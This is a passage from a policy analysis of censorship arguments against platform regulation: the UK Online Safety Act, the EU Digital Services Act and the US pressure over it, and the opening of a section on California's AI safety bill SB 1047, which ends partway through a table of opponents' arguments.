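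### What the supporters of the duties answered

In a letter to the Commons committee examining the bill, the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2022) replied that the free speech groups had understated the existing risk to free expression. Platforms already delete lawful posts under rules that they write themselves and apply as they like. On this view, a law that made them publish those rules and follow them could protect speakers.

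Groups working against abuse raised a different objection, that much harmful material is lawful. Holocaust denial, for example, is not in itself a crime in Britain, and the Antisemitism Policy Trust argued for keeping duties that would cover such content. The suicide prevention charity Samaritans pointed out that self-harm material is still dangerous to people after they turn 18.

Ian Russell's daughter Molly died in 2017, aged 14, after viewing self-harm content online, and in September 2022 a coroner found that such content had contributed to her death. When the bill missed its expected return to the Commons on 1 November, Russell warned that further delay could cost young lives (Hatton, 2022, *Decision to further delay Online Safety Bill could cost young lives*). His warning put pressure on ministers to pass a bill quickly, even an imperfect one.

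### The charge inside the governing party

On 13 July 2022, six days after Boris Johnson announced he would resign as prime minister, the government postponed the remaining Commons debates on the bill until his successor took office. Kemi Badenoch, a candidate to succeed him, welcomed the delay, saying the bill was in no fit state to become law and that "we should not be legislating for hurt feelings". The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, publicly asked her which part of the bill did that.

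The bill's duties concerning adults required a risk of "significant harm", which is a good deal more than hurt feelings. Badenoch's phrase about hurt feelings fitted a different clause somewhat better, one that would have made it a crime to send a message meant to cause psychological harm amounting to at least serious distress. It still worked as a slogan because few people outside Parliament knew the difference between a duty on a platform and a criminal offence.

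Liz Truss won the leadership after promising to protect free speech in the bill. Nine organisations, including Index, Big Brother Watch and Liberty, reminded the new culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, of that promise in a joint letter, according to CARE's *Civil liberties groups urge overhaul of Online Safety Bill* (2022). They wrote that the draft created a "two-tier system" by restricting lawful speech simply because it appeared online. Truss resigned within weeks, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, kept Donelan in the post. On 28 November, Donelan announced the withdrawal of the adult duties.

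Donelan defended the change in the critics' terms, saying that companies and future governments could not use the revised bill "as a licence to censor legitimate views". She also dropped the offence that came closest to Badenoch's description.

The censorship charge very probably caused this deletion. The deleted clauses were the ones critics had attacked, the minister gave the critics' reason for removing them, and she acted soon after leadership contests in which candidates had competed to promise free speech. The Molly Rose Foundation, which campaigns in Molly Russell's memory, evidently saw the deletion as a concession made to get the bill passed. In *Online Safety Bill To Be Watered Down*, it said it was disappointed but would accept the loss if it was necessary to get the bill to the House of Lords by Christmas.

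Other causes also contributed to the removal of the adult duty. In December 2021 a committee of both Houses had already recommended replacing it with narrower rules tied to existing law. The government had also never settled its list of harmful content, so it was asking MPs to approve duties without telling them what content these would cover. And without the change of prime minister, Dorries might well have pushed her version through. Big Brother Watch's *Save Free Speech Online!* tells supporters that "together, we forced the previous government" to drop the plans. The group has an interest in that account, as Brazil's lobbyists did in theirs, but here the text supports much of it.

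### The old text and the new

Donelan called the replacement a "triple shield". Platforms would have to remove illegal content and content that their own terms prohibited, and give adults tools to limit what they saw.

| | Bill of March 2022 | After the amendments of November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Who names the lawful but harmful content | The culture secretary, with Parliament's approval | The bill itself, in a short list for the user tools |
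| Risk assessment for adults | Required of the largest platforms | Deleted |
| Treatment of the named content | Choose one of four options, publish the choice and apply it | Offer adults tools to reduce their exposure to it |
| Removal of other lawful posts | Mostly left to each platform's terms | Only where the terms clearly allow it, with a right of appeal |
| Crime of causing serious distress by message | Created | Dropped; older communications offences stay |
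| Lawful content harmful to children | Assess the risk and protect children from it | Kept |

The government said the bill would no longer define types of legal content that companies had to address. Brookings called that misleading because the duty to provide tools still applied to listed types, including material about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, and abuse based on race, religion, sex or disability. Parliament had removed a minister's power to draw up a list but had written its own. The change still matters because a minister's list could have been extended by regulation, while changing Parliament's list takes a new law.

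Big Brother Watch objected that the second layer of the shield would have the state back whatever rules a technology company chose to write, including rules against lawful speech. Brookings worried that it would stop platforms from acting on a new kind of harmful post until they had rewritten their terms.

The deletion did not affect the false information offence, the clause that restricts speech most directly. Free speech groups had also asked that the law not compel companies to scan private messages (Johnson, Bukovská and colleagues, *The Online Safety Bill must be completely overhauled*), but Parliament kept a power that could be used that way.

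The Act kept the category of lawful but harmful content in full for children. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks and keep harmful material away from them. According to a House of Commons Library briefing of October 2026, this material includes content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, content that shows or encourages serious violence, and bullying. Donelan's amendments made these duties stricter by requiring platforms to explain how they enforce their age limits. Few critics had described child protection as censorship, so a minister could answer the free speech objection without weakening these duties.

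The extra duties for the largest services, including the tools for adults and the rules on terms of service, are due in 2027. Four years after Donelan's announcement, only the first layer of her shield, which covers illegal content, was fully in effect.

### Age checks and the campaign for repeal

To keep lawful material from children, a website has to find out which of its users are children. Ofcom's rules on age checks took effect on 25 July 2025, and adults had to upload a photograph or identity document to see pornography and some other content. The BBC found that X and Reddit were also hiding posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from users who had not proved their age. This looked like what critics had predicted in 2021, except that platforms were hiding lawful posts under the child protection duties that remained in the Act, not the adult duties that had been removed.

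A petition to repeal the Act gained more than half a million signatures within weeks, even though polls found that most people supported the age checks. The government replied that it had no plans for repeal. MPs debated the petition on 15 December 2025, but petition debates do not end in a binding vote, and the law did not change.

Reform UK, the right-wing party that then led national polls, promised on 28 July 2025 to repeal the Act. Zia Yusuf, a senior party figure, called it dystopian. Nigel Farage, the party's leader, conceded he had no perfect alternative for protecting children. The next day the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said Farage was on the side of people like Jimmy Savile, the late television presenter and serial child abuser. Kyle's remark was unfair to people who worried about identity checks. It also showed ministers countering the censorship frame with a child protection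 frame, which Brazil's government had found harder to do for a bill that covered many other subjects.

On 1 August X published a statement saying that the breadth of the Act's rules risked obscuring its laudable aims, and that free speech would suffer. In December Google also objected, to an Ofcom proposal that platforms should limit the spread of "potentially illegal" posts, Donaldson (2025) reported in *Google slams Labour over online free speech*. Google had a point, since such a post may turn out to be lawful, and when news moves fast, slowing its spread while a platform decides can matter as much as deleting it. Supporters of the proposal can answer that a violent video does most of its damage in the first hours.

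The dispute later reached party politics. In May 2026 Index on Censorship (2026) took Reform's side after people on TikTok had challenged the party's videos as hateful. It predicted a "tit-for-tat war" in which each side tried to silence the other, and blamed the Online Safety Act for enabling it. But a platform can remove a party's video under its own rules, and the challenge to Reform's videos does not show that the Act prompted it.

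### Pressure from Washington

American officials began making the censorship charge in early 2025. State Department staff raised free speech with Ofcom in London that March, and Ofcom answered that its rules dealt with illegal content and with material harmful to children. It could say this only because the adult duties had been removed. Vice President JD Vance nevertheless said that Britain was on a "dark path", as Thompson (2025) recounts in *Google says Online Safety Act is a threat to free speech*, an article for the campaign group Free Speech Union. In August the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned American companies that they might break US law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy the British or EU rules.

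Trade gave these complaints more force. In December 2025 the United States suspended a £31 billion technology agreement with Britain. Donaldson's report for GB News, a broadcaster on which Farage has presented a show, attributed the suspension to frustration over the Online Safety Act. Other press accounts gave more weight to Britain's food standards and its digital services tax, which falls mainly on large US companies. Speech rules may have been one grievance among several, and the suspension does not show that Washington would have acted over them alone.

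The pressure could still have affected whether ministers restored the duties that Donelan deleted. False claims about the killer of three girls in Southport helped to start riots in August 2024, after which Labour ministers considered bringing back rules on lawful but harmful content. Kyle said in January 2025 that he had inherited an unsatisfactory law. But according to the House of Commons Library's account in October 2026, the Act still protected everyone from illegal content and only under-18s from harmful content. To restore the adult duties, ministers would have had to reopen a law that Ofcom was still implementing, revive a dispute that the Conservatives had settled, and risk American retaliation. It is hard to say how much the risk of retaliation mattered.

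Ofcom has still acted against American services. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information, and 4chan has challenged its authority in a US court. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualised images of real people made with Grok, X's built-in AI chatbot. By October X, which had accused the Act of overreach, was filing quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that month that X had changed (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He was judging his own organisation's success, but X was at least reporting to the regulator rather than defying it.

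### No repeal by December 2026

Three years after the Act became law, the internet lawyer Smith (2026) wrote in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that "no-one is happy". Smith belonged to the Legal to Say campaign in 2021 and still thinks the law's foundations are defective. His best argument is about foreseeability, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance what a law requires. When a platform removes a post to meet its duties under the Act, it affects the user's right to free expression, so the rules have to be clear enough for users as well as companies. He also points out how many services the Act covers. The government itself estimated 100,000 worldwide, and four in five of the British ones were businesses with fewer than ten staff. A volunteer who runs a small forum is far less able than Google to judge a borderline post, and may find it safer to delete the post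 or close the forum.

Members of Parliament have recently asked for more regulation. At a Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties began. Supporters of the Act complain that Ofcom is too slow and too cautious. Ofcom replies that it must consult, gather evidence and consider human rights law. Free speech critics wanted these safeguards, among other things, and they are part of the reason enforcement is slow.

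A change of prime minister had helped the critics of 2022, but a later one did not help the repeal campaign. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer by the summer of 2026, and Clarity, a public relations agency that advises on online safety policy, described a widespread view that something had to be done whoever was in power. The government had announced a ban on social media for under-16s, to start in spring 2027. Badenoch, by then the Conservative leader, had called for such a ban in January. In July, Paige Collings and Jillian York argued on Techdirt that the ban would make users of all ages prove who they are and cut teenagers off from educational videos, local events and distant friends. Like the 2021 campaign, their objection concerns lawful speech, but this time neither Labour nor the Conservatives have taken it up. Reform has promised to repeal the Act, but it would first have to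 win a general election, which need not take place until 2029.

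## The EU Digital Services Act: attacked mainly after it became law

Opponents of the Brazilian and British bills called them censorship while legislators could still rewrite them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) faced much less of this criticism before it passed. The loudest attacks came afterward, mostly from the United States, when critics could no longer stop the law but could still hope to influence its enforcement.

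### An easy passage

In January 2022 the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the DSA by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions. Its negotiators agreed on a text with the member states in April, and on 5 July Parliament approved the final version by 539 votes to 54, with 30 abstentions. Opposition to the DSA shrank as it neared adoption, unlike opposition to Brazil's bill, which grew over time.

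One reason is that members did not have to decide what speech to ban, because the DSA left that to existing laws. It had no equivalent of Britain's planned duties on lawful content for adults, and it let the largest platforms choose how to reduce the systemic risks they found. Digital rights groups did raise free speech objections, especially to proposals for fixed removal deadlines, which would have encouraged platforms to remove too much. The final text has no general removal deadline.

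Many European politicians also worried about censorship by the platforms themselves. When Twitter permanently suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, Angela Merkel's spokesman called the ban problematic. The DSA addressed that worry by requiring platforms to explain removals and hear appeals, so its supporters could present the law as a protection for speech.

Companies lobbied hard on the DSA, but mostly over issues other than censorship, such as targeted advertising and checks on marketplace sellers. In a plan that leaked in October 2020, Google proposed stressing the costs of new rules to consumers and enlisting American allies against Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market. Elon Musk, who later became the law's best-known opponent, appeared in a video with Breton in May 2022, while he was in the process of buying Twitter, and said the DSA matched his own thinking.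 The EU published the law in its Official Journal on the day Musk completed the purchase (Peers, 2025, *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*).

### How a law that bans no words could change what people may say

A platform could obey every article of the DSA without deleting any lawful posts. The strongest version of the censorship charge is compatible with this, because it concerns the incentives the law creates.

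The largest platforms must reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections, and a recital in the law's preamble mentions information that is not illegal. A company can respond by redesigning a feature, adding labels or changing its recommendation system, but it can also ban more content. If it misjudges what will satisfy the Commission, it can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

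The Commission's non-binding documents help companies guess what it will accept. The Commission calls the EU's code of conduct on disinformation a relevant benchmark for compliance, and it may accept a company's adherence to the hate speech code as a suitable way of reducing risk. In 2024 it also issued election guidelines recommending steps such as making disinformation less prominent. Companies that follow these documents can cite them if the Commission asks what they did, instead of having to devise and defend their own measures.

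Most large platforms also apply one set of rules worldwide. If a company rewrites those rules to satisfy Brussels, American users have to follow them too, even though no official has ordered anything removed. Finding out whether this happens takes evidence from inside the companies, and the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives obtained some by subpoena.

### Two examples from the committee's first report

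Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed ten companies in 2025, the last of them OpenAI, for their communications with foreign governments about content moderation. In *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), his staff called the DSA a comprehensive censorship law that targeted political speech, mostly by conservatives.

Their best-known example comes from a closed workshop that the Commission held for platforms on 7 May 2025. One exercise included a hypothetical post saying "we need to take back our country", and the staff wrote that the Commission had labelled this common political statement illegal hate speech. The committee's Democrats supplied the missing context in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The imaginary user had also posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise"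 and had repeatedly harassed a 16-year-old girl.

The exercise therefore does not show that the Commission regards the phrase alone as illegal. But the materials did describe such comments as "coded language", and a moderator who learned to treat the phrase as a warning sign might flag it in an ordinary argument about immigration. So the exercise supports a worry about over-removal, which is a much smaller claim than the one the Republican staff made.

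In another example, from November 2024, the Polish research institute NASK flagged a TikTok post arguing that electric cars were neither ecological nor economical. This was plainly political speech, and it is hard to see why a public body should have objected to it. TikTok reviewed the post and found "No Violation", which the Republican summary left out. The case is evidence that a public body overreached, but also that a platform could refuse its request.

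The committee's two other national cases are no stronger as evidence about the DSA. French police asked X to remove a satirical post about immigration on 11 June 2023, more than two months before the DSA's duties applied to the largest platforms. In December 2024 German authorities flagged a post demanding deportations as incitement, and X seems to have removed it. According to the Democrats, the post read "deport the whole lot of them" and accompanied a story about a crime by a Syrian immigrant. Readers could take it as abuse of Syrians or as a crude demand about criminals, and the legal distinction between the two comes from German criminal law, not the DSA.

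The Democrats' reply also has a weakness. They cited Commission figures showing that platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms, and that official orders account for less than 0.001 percent of removals. These figures are evidence against the claim that governments order mass deletions, but not against the claim that the DSA influences the terms themselves, because a removal under a rule that a company wrote to satisfy the Commission would still count as the company's own decision. The Democrats accepted that over-removal might become a legitimate concern.

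### The stronger evidence about worldwide rules

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a House Judiciary Committee staff report published in February, gave better evidence on that point. According to an internal TikTok summary from March 2024, which cited the company's lawyers, changes to TikTok's worldwide Community Guidelines were mainly for compliance with the DSA. The new rules covered "coded statements" that normalise unequal treatment, and misinformation that undermines public trust. Categories this broad could catch a good deal of lawful argument.

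The Democrats had written in 2025 that the DSA does not force companies to change their worldwide rules, since they can adopt regional ones. They were right about the law, but TikTok changed its worldwide rules anyway. The Republican staff replied that separate national rules are unworkable, because users can disguise their location and tracking it would threaten their privacy. Their own evidence weakens this argument, because it shows that TikTok wrote a special moderation guide for Slovakia's election in September 2023. TikTok could therefore at least adapt its moderation to one country. A company that adopts worldwide rules is choosing the cheaper and simpler option.

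The Slovak guide is also troubling because it classed statements such as "There are only two genders" as hate speech, although TikTok noted that some of the opinions on its list were common in Slovak politics. The staff presented the guide as the result of Commission pressure. The documents they described show that the Commission held meetings before elections, but not that it asked for these phrases to be listed. TikTok could have drawn up a clumsy list on its own.

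The evidence on how voluntary the codes were is more mixed. Companies could leave the disinformation code, but they could expect questions from the Commission if they did. Google employees wrote in June 2023 that the company did not really have a choice about taking part in meetings under the code, and that the Commission strongly influenced the agenda. Yet X had left the code that May, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact checks to search results or YouTube videos. The Republican staff described an October 2023 investigation into X as retaliation for leaving, but the Commission press release they cited announced a request for information, an earlier and milder step. Formal proceedings followed in December and did cover Community Notes, X's substitute for professional fact-checkers.

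The dispute over the election guidelines involves the same ambiguity. The staff called the guidelines obligatory, relying on Meta's notes of a March 2024 meeting. According to the notes, Prabhat Agarwal, the head of the Commission's DSA enforcement unit, said that companies departing from the guidelines would need alternatives that were "equal or better". TF1 Info, a French broadcaster's fact-checking service, objected that the staff had confused recommendations with legal obligations, according to *House Judiciary Report Says EU’s DSA Reaches Beyond Europe*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news. The distinction is correct, since the Commission can fine a company for breaching the DSA but not for ignoring a guideline. Still, if Meta's notes are accurate, companies had good reason to treat the guidelines as a minimum standard.

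The Commission dismissed the claim that it had interfered in national elections as "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). The staff's most dramatic case was Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after intelligence services alleged a Russian-backed campaign on TikTok. TikTok told the Commission that it had found no evidence of the alleged network of 25,000 accounts. That is a serious reason to doubt the intelligence services' account, but a Romanian court annulled the vote, and it did not need the DSA to do so.

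Much of the February report concerns events before the DSA applied. The hate speech code dates from 2016, the disinformation code from 2018, and the Commission pressed platforms about COVID-19 vaccine claims from 2020. In November 2021 the Commission asked TikTok how it planned to deal with disinformation about vaccinating children "starting in the US". Critics can fairly call this official pressure on lawful speech. But officials could apply such pressure without the DSA, and could continue if the EU repealed it. Supporters can add that the DSA's published reports and appeal rights make such pressure easier to discover and challenge.

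### Thierry Breton's letter

Critics most often cite an open letter as proof of censorship. On 12 August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on X, Breton wrote to Musk that "spillovers" of harmful content from the United States into the EU might lead to measures under the DSA, and that the Commission would not hesitate to use all the tools it had. The Commission was already investigating X.

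Breton's letter is difficult to defend. He reminded X of his powers over it just before a political broadcast in another country, though he did not order it to cancel the interview or remove anything. The danger of vague duties is that they let an official make such hints without naming an unlawful post.

It is less clear what the letter proves about the Commission as a whole. Officials said that Breton had acted without approval. The interview went ahead, and he resigned in September. Jordan's staff wrote that he resigned after the committee had "engaged" with him. That order of events is correct, but Breton blamed Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, who had asked France to nominate someone else for the next term.

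The staff also disputed the claim that Breton was the only offender. In May 2024 another senior commissioner, Vera Jourova, travelled to California to meet TikTok's chief executive. When TikTok asked whether she wanted to discuss preparations for EU elections only or American ones as well, her office answered "both". She had no obvious official reason to discuss an American election with a company she helped to regulate, but the emails only record a topic for the meeting and contain no demand to remove anything.

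### Who spread the charge

In Britain, free speech groups developed the censorship argument and politicians took it up later. From the start of 2025, the critics of the DSA with the largest audiences were companies and the US government. Early that year, X's global affairs team said that enforcement against the company would be an unprecedented act of political censorship. *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* (Lima-Strong and Jahangir, 2025) reports that X repeatedly shared Jordan's first report with its users. Musk had a financial interest in the outcome and owned one of the main channels for the argument.

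Jordan backed the censorship charge with documents and gave it official status. He issued subpoenas and reports, and led a congressional delegation to Europe in the summer of 2025. He then held a hearing on 3 September. Jahangir and Lima-Strong (2025), in *US House Judiciary Hearing on ‘Europe’s Threat to American Speech and Innovation’*, described it as a partisan dispute over what counts as censorship. The witnesses included Nigel Farage and Lorcán Price, a lawyer for the Christian legal group ADF International. Through Price, Jordan could present a European critic with legal arguments, and the group could reach an American audience.

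NetChoice, a trade association whose funders include Google, Meta and X, praised Jordan's work, but its own complaint was about trade. It urged American negotiators to resist "EU digital protectionism", which fits the lobbying of 2020 to 2022. A possible reason, according to *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, is that large platforms had wanted concessions from the EU for years and some could welcome the chance to get them through the Trump administration.

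The State Department called the DSA "Orwellian". In August 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable instructing American diplomats to press EU governments and regulators about it. The cable cited both restrictions on Americans' speech and costs to American companies.

The European response was also political. EPC's *The US GOP's disinformation on Europe's Digital Rules* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, defends the DSA's judicial oversight and calls the censorship frame a deliberate tactic. The courts are a real safeguard, which the Republican summary covers only briefly. But the commentary does not examine the company documents, and even if Republicans used the censorship frame cynically, that would not show that the TikTok summary was wrong.

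### Visas, tariffs and Brazil

The US government first opposed the DSA through trade policy. The Office of the US Trade Representative listed the law as a trade barrier, and the administration raised it in the 2025 tariff talks. EU officials called the law a red line. The July agreement set a 15 percent tariff on most European goods, and the two sides then publicly disagreed over whether the DSA was still negotiable. On 25 August Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory.

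In May 2025 Rubio also announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring protected expression in the United States. Just before Christmas the State Department applied the policy to Breton and four leaders of organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Rubio called them agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex". Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression who had testified at Jordan's hearing, replied in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026) that no such censorship existed. He argues persuasively that the DSA does not discriminate against political opinions, but his flat denial leaves out Breton's letter and the TikTok documents.

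Breton had left office 15 months earlier, so the visa ban could not change his decisions, but it could still deter others. The DSA relies partly on outside researchers and campaigners to find problems that platforms miss, and they now had to consider whether this work might get them barred from the United States.

The United States treated Brazil more harshly. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods in a letter to President Lula, complaining about the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro and what he called censorship orders from Brazilian courts to American social media companies. At the end of the month he signed the tariff order, with exemptions for many products, and the US Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who had issued many of the court orders. Unlike the DSA, those orders concerned particular posts and accounts, so Washington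 could point to a more direct restriction on speech.

Brazil went ahead with its plans to regulate platforms. Congress passed its child protection law for online services in August, and in September the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. The United States lifted the sanctions on Moraes on 12 December, two days after the Chamber of Deputies voted to shorten the sentences of Bolsonaro and his allies. The US government evidently cared at least as much about Bolsonaro as about platform rules, so the episode is poor evidence of what would happen in a dispute about speech alone.

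### What the fine on X punished

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. Jordan's staff called the fine a pretext for punishing X for defending free speech.

The Commission found three breaches, none of which involved leaving up a post. The DSA prohibits designs that deceive users, and the Commission concluded that X broke this rule by selling the blue checkmark to anyone. Twitter had once used the checkmark to identify public figures and other accounts whose identity it had checked, so people could mistake a paying customer for a verified one, which exposed them to scams. The Commission also found that X broke two transparency rules because it did not properly maintain a searchable public archive of its advertisements or give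 researchers adequate access to public data.

Critics can still object that these rules touch on speech. A checkmark is a statement by X about an account, and the law obliges X to publish an archive, so US courts might treat either as a question of compelled speech. Jordan's staff also complained that the Commission's decision would make X give researchers around the world data about Americans. That complaint raises legitimate questions about territory and privacy, but it has little to do with whether users can post their opinions.

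The timing makes a pretext less likely. The Commission set out the same three breaches in its preliminary findings of July 2024, a month before Breton's letter and well before Trump returned to office. It then took almost 17 months to reach a decision. The Irish Times' *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels* (2025) reported that officials had spent more than a year strengthening the case because they expected X to appeal. The fine was also far smaller than press reports had predicted in April 2025, when they put it at more than $1 billion. The Commission may have become more cautious, or the reports may have assumed that it would also rule on illegal content and disinformation, which it left for later.

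Musk responded by calling for the abolition of the EU. In early 2026 he and his companies asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. X's arguments include procedural flaws and bias, according to *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. X also worked to comply. The Commission accepted its plan for fixing the advertising archive and researcher access in mid-July, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) and other reports.

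On 24 September, the US government asked to join the case on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission reached beyond its territory and ignored the usual legal separation between a company and its owner by holding Musk personally liable. A senior department official accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach". Other parts of the administration had called the DSA censorship over the previous year, but the department's lawyers based their argument on jurisdiction and company law, probably because a fine over checkmarks and archives gave them little basis for a censorship argument.

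The Commission answered the next day that the EU had a sovereign right to make laws protecting its citizens and that it was ready to defend its decision (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

### Enforcement after the fine

The Commission acted more often under the DSA after 2025, which suggests that American pressure had not weakened the law. Chapman (2026) wrote in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* that even specialists were struck by the pace of enforcement in July 2026.

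| Date | Company | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | X | Fine of €120 million | Checkmarks, advertising archive, researcher access |
| 28 May 2026 | Temu | Fine of €200 million | Poor assessment of risks from illegal products |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| 20 July 2026 | AliExpress | Fine of €550 million | Illegal products |
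| 24 July 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Safety of minors' accounts |
| 3 December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Scam advertisements |

A preliminary finding lets a company see the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The Meta finding of 3 December followed an investigation that began in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times to people in the EU. A few days earlier, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta had promised to make it easier for users to report illegal content and contest its moderation decisions. Easier appeals help people whose lawful posts a platform has wrongly deleted, which many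 free speech critics want.

The EU did not weaken the law's text either. In October 2026 it still required the largest platforms to assess the same systemic risks as in 2022, and that August it had added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services under its strictest rules. The think tank CER had predicted that the EU would not withdraw its technology laws under American pressure, because members of the European Parliament broadly supported them. The pressure may even have protected the law. Many officials in Brussels wanted lighter regulation for economic reasons, but *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA, reports that they privately thought the American attacks made this harder. Any politician who proposed cutting the DSA risked looking as if Washington had forced the change.

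The choice of cases is harder to interpret. The two largest fines in the table went to Chinese marketplaces over unsafe products, counterfeits and similar goods. The Commission took about ten months to get from preliminary findings to a fine for Temu and 13 months for AliExpress, compared with almost 17 for X. X's was the first such case, so it would probably have been slower anyway. But none of the steps in the table settles how far a platform must go in reducing lawful political falsehoods, the question on which critics have the strongest case. The Commission may be avoiding a fight with Washington, or it may find a missing archive easier to prove than harm to civic discourse. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) offers a third explanation, that children's safety and platform design had become the Commission's priorities. Sarah K writes for the Center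 for Countering Digital Hate, whose chief executive was one of the people Rubio barred, so the organisation has an interest in showing that enforcement works.

The slowest case concerns Grok and the sexualised images that also led to Ofcom's investigation of X. Some of the images showed children, and child abuse images are illegal throughout the EU, so the Commission did not need to settle any argument about political speech. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December 2026. Vergnolle asked what it could achieve on more disputed content if it could not act effectively on these images.

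## California's SB 1047: defeated mostly on other grounds

Critics of the Brazilian, British and European laws made censorship one of their main complaints, but opponents of California's SB 1047 rarely mentioned free speech. Governor Gavin Newsom did not give it as a reason when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The bill had wide support in the legislature. The state Senate approved an early version 32 to 1 in May, LAist reported. In late August the Assembly passed the amended text 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. By September its opponents had to persuade only the governor, whereas opponents of Brazil's bill had to win over dozens of deputies.

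### What the final bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it repeatedly, so much of the argument concerned wording that he later changed. The final text covered models above the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A company that fine-tuned one of these models, meaning it trained the model further on new data, would have had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

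SB 1047 required a developer to have a safety protocol ready before training began. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of these duties as having a policy, telling the state what it is and then following it. The shutdown duty applied to training runs and to copies that the developer controlled.

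Besides the yearly audit, the bill would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement to the attorney general. Companies would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

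The bill would also have protected some speech. A developer could not have stopped employees from telling the state that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punished them for it, even if the company had broken no law. Employees would also have had an anonymous channel for complaints inside the company. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these provisions in their lengthy letters to lawmakers.

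### Ten texts against the bill

Companies, business associations, think tanks and members of Congress wrote against the bill throughout the summer, and ten of their texts show the range of their arguments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, and OpenAI (2024), the maker of ChatGPT, wrote on their own behalf. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, set out her objections in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) followed it with a second letter twelve days later.

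Fourteen business groups signed the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, wrote *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), and two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, wrote *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024). Think tanks and industry groups signed two joint letters, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* before the August amendments and its *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) after them. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, published a page of objections titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

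The table marks an argument wherever the writers used it, even in a single sentence.

| Text | Innovation or economy | Open source | Start-ups, small firms | Weak evidence or standards | Federal lead | Free speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute coalition, first letter | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Chamber of Progress, undated | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
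| Lofgren for the House Science Committee Democrats, 7 August | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| OpenAI, 21 August | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| R Street Institute coalition, 27 August | yes | – | – | yes | – | – |
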